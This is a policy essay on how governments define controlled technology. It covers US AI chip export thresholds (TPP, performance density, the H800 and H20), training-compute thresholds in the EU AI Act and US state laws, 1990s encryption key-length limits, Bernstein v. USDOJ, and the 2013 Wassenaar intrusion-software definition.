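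Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so developers train them mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip launched in 2020, can perform at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second but 312 trillion 16-bit ones. APP excludes the 16-bit operations because officials decided in 2006 that short operations distorted the measure, but for AI these were most of what officials now wanted to control.

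The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), published that October, therefore used a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The 2023 revision named this total processing performance (TPP) and defined it as

$$TPP = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}.$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. By convention this counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives.

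The A100 can perform 156 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is $2 \times 156 \times 16 = 4{,}992$. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same.

In 2022 a chip needed an export licence for China if it reached 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was a reasonable way to identify chips for large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. The A100 met both conditions. Ordinary gaming cards had slower links, so they stayed outside the control however fast they calculated.

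### Chips designed to fall below the line

The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so missing one was enough to avoid it. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links. The H800, a version of the newer H100 with similarly slower links, followed in 2023. When the government changed the conditions that October, Nvidia designed the H20. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds.

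| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, but the chip was still legal to sell to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s and reported results comparable to those of leading American models. The chips' slower links made extra work for its engineers but didn't prevent the training that the rule was supposed to hinder.

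The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry. The bureau's stated reason, Export Compliance Daily reported, was that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The bureau dropped link speed as a criterion, which CSET says Nvidia had designed its products for China around.

Performance density replaced it. This is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the change responded to the use of many smaller chips with the same combined power as one restricted chip. A small chip can have a high density even though its TPP is low.

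The 2023 entry has two categories. The upper one covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if its density is 5.92 or more. The lower one covers two groups of weaker chips:

- those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The bureau also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centres. This made a chip's intended use part of a definition that had relied on physical measurements. Even so, CSET notes that the new entry covered some powerful gaming chips as well as data-centre chips too weak for frontier training.

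The H20 missed the first group by about 30 points of TPP, and its density of about 2.9 kept it out of the second. It calculated much more slowly than the H100 but could read its memory faster, which matters a great deal when a model is answering questions. TPP doesn't measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 anyway, along with any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July the company said the government had promised to grant licences.

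Officials had meanwhile extended controls beyond the processor. In December 2024, they set a limit on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the bureau believed that all high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded the limit. A limit that low effectively bans a whole type of product and leaves designers very little room to make a version that falls below it.

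ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes another change, from January 2025. When a factory exports an advanced logic chip, the rules presume that the chip belongs in the upper category and is meant for data centres, unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption reduces false negatives but increases false positives, as does the Linux verifier's practice of rejecting any program it can't prove safe.

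### The rules in December 2026

The controls are still based on TPP, but a chip's score now matters less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, lets officials consider exports to China case by case, where they previously presumed refusal, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, which puts the limit just above the score of an existing product.

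The new limit is more than four times the 2022 threshold. The bureau cited the security benefits of American leadership in AI, whereas commercial availability drove the increases of the 1990s. It also required that a product already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, which makes it harder to design a chip to fit the limit.

Shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. In the 1990s a brochure was enough proof of a product's performance, but now an independent American laboratory must confirm it for each shipment before the shipment leaves. The laboratory may test a representative sample, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

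Advanced chips also need a licence, wherever they are going, if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Holland & Knight, 2026). The January rule keeps the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so a Chinese company can face a stricter policy in Malaysia than in China.

All these rules governed the movement of chips, but a company can also use chips by renting access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or the other embargoed countries. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences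 for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that work as a unified whole. The law firm expects both the figure and the method of adding up sites to need industry comment. Officials faced the same difficulty with CTP in 1994, when they had to decide which connected processors made up one computer.

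The threshold is low compared with frontier training. At full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A limit on speed also applies to both training and inference. The bureau made one exception based on purpose, for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. A supplier can't confirm that purpose from the chips' specifications, so it has to investigate the customer.

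### Cost, delay and smuggling

Hardware thresholds have succeeded as written definitions. Exporters can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) before selling it, and a laboratory can check the result. The weakness was in the numbers chosen. The 2022 rule left the H800 on legal sale for about seven months, and the 2023 rule left the H20 on legal sale for longer. Both chips complied fully with the rule in force, so stricter enforcement would not have prevented their sale.

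Defenders of such controls can accept all this and still argue that a crude limit is worth having if it makes the forbidden activity slower and more expensive. The A800, H800 and H20 were each worse than the chips they replaced in at least one important respect. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. His testimony is useful because DeepSeek was one of the companies the controls were supposed to slow down, but he could not show how much faster it would have moved without them.

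Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips was selling for $2.8 million on the black market, and that Chinese companies were running short of both rented computing and chips they could legally buy. Nvidia had also begun requiring partners that rent out its chips abroad to meet a 51 percent non-Chinese quota.

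The November rule seems to have caused disruption within two weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. It is too early to know how much these disruptions will delay Chinese AI development.

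The same analysis contains the best evidence against the defenders. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, have ended up in China. The estimate rests partly on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap suggests that many servers pass through other countries. These figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to export, but servers on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. The estimate also uses private data that outsiders can't check.

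Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure of the controls, but it differs from the H800 case. Everyone involved can tell that a smuggled B300 exceeds the control threshold, so a better formula would not have stopped it at the border.

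## Defining frontier training by the amount of computation

A chip's rating gives the most work it can do in a second, whatever it is running. Training compute is closer to what AI laws regulate, because it measures the work done to train a particular model. Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used it to decide which models count as the most advanced.

Nearly all of these laws impose duties on developers who exceed the compute threshold, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. A developer just above the threshold has to do some extra work, so an imprecise threshold does limited harm. Under a ban, the same developer would have to abandon the training run, and a threshold set too high or too low would do much more harm.

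### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (roughly, every weight) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so making a prediction costs about 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens needs

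$$C \approx 6PD.$$

The other method starts from the machines. If $N$ chips run for $L$ seconds, each has a peak speed of $H$ operations per second, and they achieve a fraction $U$ of that peak on average, then

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U.$$

The fraction $U$, called utilisation, is usually well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024, to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

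$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of work on H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. Taking 40 percent,

$$(3.084 \times 10^{7} \times 3{,}600) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{25}.$$

The second estimate is about 16 percent higher, perhaps because some of the chip-hours were used for work outside the main run. Both estimates are well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the threshold of 10^26 used by California, New York and Illinois.

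The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. This allowance is sensible for a forecast, but it makes the threshold less precise, because a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

The first formula can be off by much more than that. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 with all the parameters and 3.3 × 10^24 with the active ones. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the computation used, but only the larger one exceeds the European threshold. The Commission avoids this error by recommending the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

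The formula also leaves out the computation used to relate each token to the others in the same passage, which matters when passages are very long. The Commission treats this computation as negligible if a model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. It cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, but they apply that test to the model's width, which is far smaller than its parameter count. Practically every large language model passes the test as the Commission words it.

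### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and also covered data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remained in use. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to the order.

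| Law or bill | Line (operations) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
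| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement from large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not passed) | 10^25 or more | A pause in development |

The EU's AI Act uses a computation threshold to assign the burden of proof. Its strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer should estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. It can then argue, from test results or forecasts, that the model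 is not among the most advanced. Arguing that safeguards make a highly capable model safe does not exempt the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to identify general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the threshold because several of the small models on which the draft figure was based came from academic and non-profit research. The Commission also considers what a model can do. A system trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, although it produces text and is well over the threshold.

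The American state laws give developers less room to argue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The law covers a developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold, so the developer can tell whether it is covered before the run ends. Illinois and New York adopted nearly the same wording.

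New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, comes closest to a prohibition. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. That condition is easy to satisfy, but the legislature could put a much stricter one in the same sentence.

The first version of New York's law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost over $100 million at average US cloud prices. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, so the law would no longer have covered a run just over the computing threshold once the price fell below about $1.42 an hour. The amendment removed the cost test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*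 (2026).

A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would start with a threshold of 10^26 operations and let a cabinet secretary propose a replacement definition. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a recent executive order by President Trump that creates a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order sets no compute threshold and leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

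Of these, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop work that crosses a threshold. Sanders and Casar define the permanent ban by capability, but they also propose an immediate pause on advanced AI until a new federal department is running and has written rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the sponsors' summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained at that scale by mid-2025, and it estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25. The pause would therefore cover training at a scale that frontier models had reached more than three years ago.

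### What goes into the total

A compute threshold means little until someone decides which operations count toward it. The laws differ most in how they treat four techniques that developers now use heavily: fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), reinforcement learning, synthetic data (AI-generated training material) and distillation (training a smaller model to learn from a larger one).

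| | Executive Order 14110 | EU guidelines | California, New York, Illinois | New York's first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Counted | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Counted, except for training separate reward models | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Cost of generating it counted, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
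| Distillation | Not mentioned | Teacher's training not counted | Not mentioned | Student covered if its computing cost over $5 million |

The state laws count the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises the Illinois rule as covering the first run plus any material modifications to an earlier model. But a model's attempts during reinforcement learning are inference, and they can use most of the computation. The state definitions do not specify whether to include these attempts, and the difference between the totals with and without them grows as developers do more reinforcement learning.

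The Commission's broader rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate synthetic data that the developer discards. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best 10, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only computation that directly changes the weights, so one model can have two official totals.

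Safety testing doesn't count either, which avoids penalising it. Exploratory research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans" is also excluded. That exemption made sense when people ran the experiments and drew the conclusions. If an AI agent does both, the wording leaves unclear whether the computation counts.

Distillation is the most serious gap in a ban based on training computation. A student model can acquire much of its teacher model's ability without repeating the teacher's training. Under the EU guidelines, the computation used to generate private training data with the teacher should count towards the student's total, but the computation used to train the teacher does not. This is reasonable because one teacher may have many students, and the Commission would otherwise count the same training run again for each of them. But the student's total can then greatly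 understate the computation behind its abilities.

New York's first version tried to address this by covering distilled models directly. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Applying that definition required comparing the two models' capabilities, which sacrificed some of the simplicity that makes a compute threshold attractive. New York removed the definition along with the cost test.

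### Changing someone else's model

Developers often start from a model that another company has released. In the EU, everything the original developer does after the start of the main pretraining run counts as part of the same model. Under the Commission's usual test, a different company that modifies the model takes on the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If that company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

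The Commission made the test relative because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more computation than training a small one on the same text, so a fixed number would treat identical changes differently. But under the relative test, a company could add 3 × 10^25 operations to a model that originally took 10^26 and stay under the one-third threshold, even though the law presumes systemic risk in any new model trained with 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach its threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

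Under California's definition, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the 10^26-operation threshold. Someone who lightly adapts a frontier model therefore doesn't become a frontier developer, however capable the adapted model is.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate training compute cheaply before training begins, without testing for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can check the figure to some extent from records of chips and cloud use. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

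They wanted regulators to use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, and to base decisions about safeguards mainly on the findings. They did not argue that compute measures risk well. The EU's rebuttable presumption resembles this arrangement, but a flat ban above a threshold would prevent the models from being built, so regulators could not study them.

Responding to this kind of policy, Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning, access to tools and prompting a model to reason step by step can all improve performance with little or no extra training compute. She also doubted that anyone could predict a model's particular abilities from its compute.

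One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the $6PD$ formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. She suggested thresholds that move with the distribution of models released each year, combined with other measures of risk.

The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest, since Heim and Koessler also called compute an imperfect proxy. They mainly disagree about whether a filter that misses some dangerous models is still worth having. It probably is for reporting duties, because a missed model leaves the government no worse informed than before, but a ban that misses a dangerous model has failed at its main task.

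### Capable models below the lines

Evidence since then has mostly strengthened Hooker's argument. DeepSeek's V3, whose reported results rivalled those of leading American models, was trained with about a third of the compute at the EU's threshold. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. It was among the strongest open models of its time, but neither the European presumption nor the proposed American pause would have covered its pretraining.

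DeepSeek then turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, largely through reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, V3 scored 39 percent and R1 scored 80 percent. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 percent of what V3 had needed. If another company had given V3 the same training, it would have used far less computation than the Commission's one-third threshold. The Commission could still have treated that company as a provider, because its underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, but it would have had to rely on judgment to decide that.

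Part of R1's improvement came from writing out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more compute for each question. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, measured this effect in December 2024 with a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 76 percent at one level of inference compute and 88 percent with about 172 times as much. Nobody had retrained the model between the two results, so both fall on the same side of any threshold based on training compute.

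Even within one company, the stronger model is not always the one trained with more compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it had found better returns from post-training a smaller model.

The cost of a given level of ability is also falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. These are costs of using models, so they partly reflect cheaper chips and don't translate directly into training compute. But some of the savings come from smaller models that do the work of larger ones.

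Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured training more directly in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimating that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace has continued, a model as good as one that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now take about 4 × 10^24. The plausible range runs from about 5 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25, so even at the slowest rate the model would be far below the American threshold.

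Defenders of thresholds reasonably answer that better methods help the largest developers too, so the most dangerous new abilities should still tend to appear first in the largest runs. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued this in 2023. Their argument supports watching those runs closely, but smaller runs eventually reach the same abilities, so it doesn't justify leaving a prohibition at a fixed number. A fixed threshold would delay those abilities for a time that depended on how fast methods improved.

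The fixed threshold also covers more and more models. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful exceeded 10^26 in July 2026, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator who wants to supervise only the frontier would therefore have to keep raising the threshold, as officials did with computer exports in the 1990s. Hooker's moving threshold suits that goal, but it would let through models with a particular dangerous ability, because a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming less dangerous. To prevent that ability, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold.

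California's Department of Technology must review the law's definition of "frontier model" every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It is also meant to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, so the review is more likely to raise the compute threshold than lower it. The legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

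### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose defining a law's scope by actor, which would avoid much of this counting. Many of the dangers they discuss depend on how a developer behaves across all its work, including how well it protects its weights and research secrets and how it uses models internally before release. A regulator who supervises the whole company can examine those practices without deciding which operations belong to which model. Bank supervisors similarly examine an institution's controls as well as its individual loans.

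The three state laws already do some of this through their $500 million test, which is based on gross revenue in the previous calendar year. That figure is easy to audit, but it measures sales rather than research. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling any product. A company like that could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework, although California's basic transparency and incident-reporting duties would apply.

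A spending test such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion a year would handle this case better, but it raises accounting questions. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, assuming rented chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total, some of them shared with the hedge fund that founded it. Whether DeepSeek would have crossed $1 billion in any year depends on whether a chip purchase is counted all at once or spread over the chip's life, and on how much of the shared equipment is counted as AI research.

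The law also has to specify when separate companies count as one. California counts affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so two independent companies that pool their chips for one model would not be affiliates. New York's amended act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a "person" to include joint ventures and groups "acting in concert". That covers more arrangements, but a court would have to decide how much cooperation is enough. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research, so if the statute became a ban, the same training run would be lawful or unlawful depending on who carried it out.

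## Defining software by its function: encryption and intrusion tools

Training compute measures the effort that went into a program, but governments have also tried to control software by what it does, first with encryption in the 1990s and then, from 2013, with tools for breaking into computers. Dual use caused trouble both times because honest users needed the same function that worried governments.

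### Key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the systems these rules mostly concerned, the key is a string of bits, and an eavesdropper who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another. A $k$-bit key has $2^k$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

The US government classed encryption software as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. It used key length as a proxy for how well a product would resist its codebreakers.

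| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second | Where the limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes | US exports after a quick review, from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years | US exports from 1997, if the company promised to develop a way for authorities to recover keys; from the end of 1998 without that promise |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years | Mass-market software under the Wassenaar Arrangement, from December 1998 |

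The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2015) that agree on common lists of goods to control. Each country applies the lists through its own laws.

Key length made a very clear definition because a developer knows it before writing the program and an inspector can find it in the specification. But once an intelligence agency can guess keys of a given length, other people soon can too. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a test message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 workstations. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, broke a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in 56 hours, using a machine that cost less than $250,000. That September the government announced it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

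The limits mainly hurt ordinary products. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad, so foreign customers had much weaker protection when they entered credit card numbers. Foreign competitors could sell stronger encryption. From 1996, the international edition of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys but gave the US government access to 24 of the bits, leaving it only 40 to guess. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported "export-grade" encryption from the 1990s, which put people with modern browsers at risk.

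### Source code as speech

The controls also covered the text of programs, which led to a constitutional challenge. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Snuffle turned a one-way hash function, a kind of program that generally needed no export licence, into an encryption program, which required one. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export Snuffle, and he sued in 1995.

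Whether code could be exported also depended on the medium. In 1994 the department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a textbook on cryptography but not a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the book.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority treated source code as a way for programmers to express ideas, and objected that officials could block publication in advance without clear limits on their discretion. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a means of controlling a computer. The majority kept its ruling narrow and, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, warned that not all software is expression.

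According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the judges sent the case back to the lower court. A judge dismissed it in 2003. In a similar case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor, another appeals court held in April 2000 that the US Constitution protects source code as speech. A ban on running certain computations would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing code, but a definition that covers both would invite the same free-speech challenge.

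### What remains of the encryption controls

The government first relaxed the controls for particular customers. In 1998 it agreed to let companies export encryption of any strength to banks, insurers, medical organisations and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, in most cases only in approved countries. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with any key length to most destinations after a technical review. Publishers of freely available source code only had to notify the government.

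The US control list still uses an old threshold: it covers products that keep data confidential with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. Modern products normally use 128 or 256 bits, so practically all of them exceed the threshold, but exclusions and exceptions free most of them from needing a licence. Akin Gump's *Comparison of Encryption and Category 4 Controls and License Exceptions* lists exclusions based on a product's primary function, its use of cryptography (for example, only to confirm a user's identity) and its sale to the mass market. Most other products can be exported to both government and private customers once the exporter or the Bureau of Industry and Security has classified them. Exporters still need a licence to send codebreaking tools and some network equipment to many foreign governments.

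### The 2013 definition of intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries added "intrusion software" to their lists. Companies had been selling repressive governments software that secretly took over the phones and computers of activists and dissidents. The drafters tried to describe what such software does.

The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) contains the full definition. A program has to be specially designed or modified to do at least one of two things:

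- avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls;
- defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox, which confines a program to a restricted part of the computer.

It must also do at least one of the following:

- extract data from a device, or change data on it;
- change the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

Each element also describes software that nobody wanted to control.

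| Element | Ordinary software that shares it |
|---|---|
| Avoids monitoring tools | A test of whether a company's antivirus program notices an intruder |
| Defeats protective countermeasures | A researcher's demonstration that a flaw in a web browser is real |
| Extracts or changes data | Backup programs, updaters and a great deal else |
| Makes a program run outside instructions | Debuggers, antivirus programs and updaters that patch software while it runs |

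The drafters anticipated some of this and excluded debuggers, which let programmers pause a program and alter it, along with tools for reverse engineering, copyright protection and tracking lost devices. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that a short list of exempt products could not cover everything security work requires. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts running programs and changes their execution path, and developers use it to monitor software and fix security flaws. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's normal execution path.

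A regulator could reply that sharing one element is not enough. An ordinary updater does not hide from antivirus software, and Microsoft did not obviously design Detours to defeat anyone's protections. But a typical exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, has both elements. It defeats a protection and then makes the target run outside instructions, whether a spy or a researcher wrote it. Researchers need to write exploits to check whether a suspected flaw is actually harmful. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told Engadget for *Weaponizing code* (2015) that "exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities", and compared them to experiments in physics.

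### Controlling the tools around the software

The Wassenaar countries controlled the technology needed to develop intrusion software, and the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, but they did not directly control intrusion software itself. They wanted to restrict the control panel that a spyware company sells to a police force, while letting researchers exchange samples of malicious programs. The distinction also means that a traveller whose laptop is infected with spyware isn't exporting a controlled item.

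Bratus and colleagues agreed with that aim but thought the distinction failed to achieve it. Researchers now share tools that find flaws and write exploits automatically, as well as samples, because a defender with thousands of possible flaws to fix has to learn quickly which ones are dangerous. Those tools generate intrusion software, so the controls covered them.

The control on technology, which covered knowledge about how to develop intrusion software, caused even more concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security interpreted it to include proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. An unpublished explanation of how to build an exploit could therefore need an export licence even if the exploit itself did not.

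The bureau tried to narrow this in published answers. RCE Security, a researcher's blog, quoted the bureau's assurance that information on how to search for a vulnerability, or on what causes one, would not need a licence. Bratus (2015) replied in a formal comment that the answers had not fixed the text's breadth or ambiguity.

### The 2015 American proposal

EU countries began applying the new controls at the start of 2015, according to EFF (2015). The United States normally turns Wassenaar decisions directly into final rules, but in May 2015 it published this one as a proposal and asked for comments.

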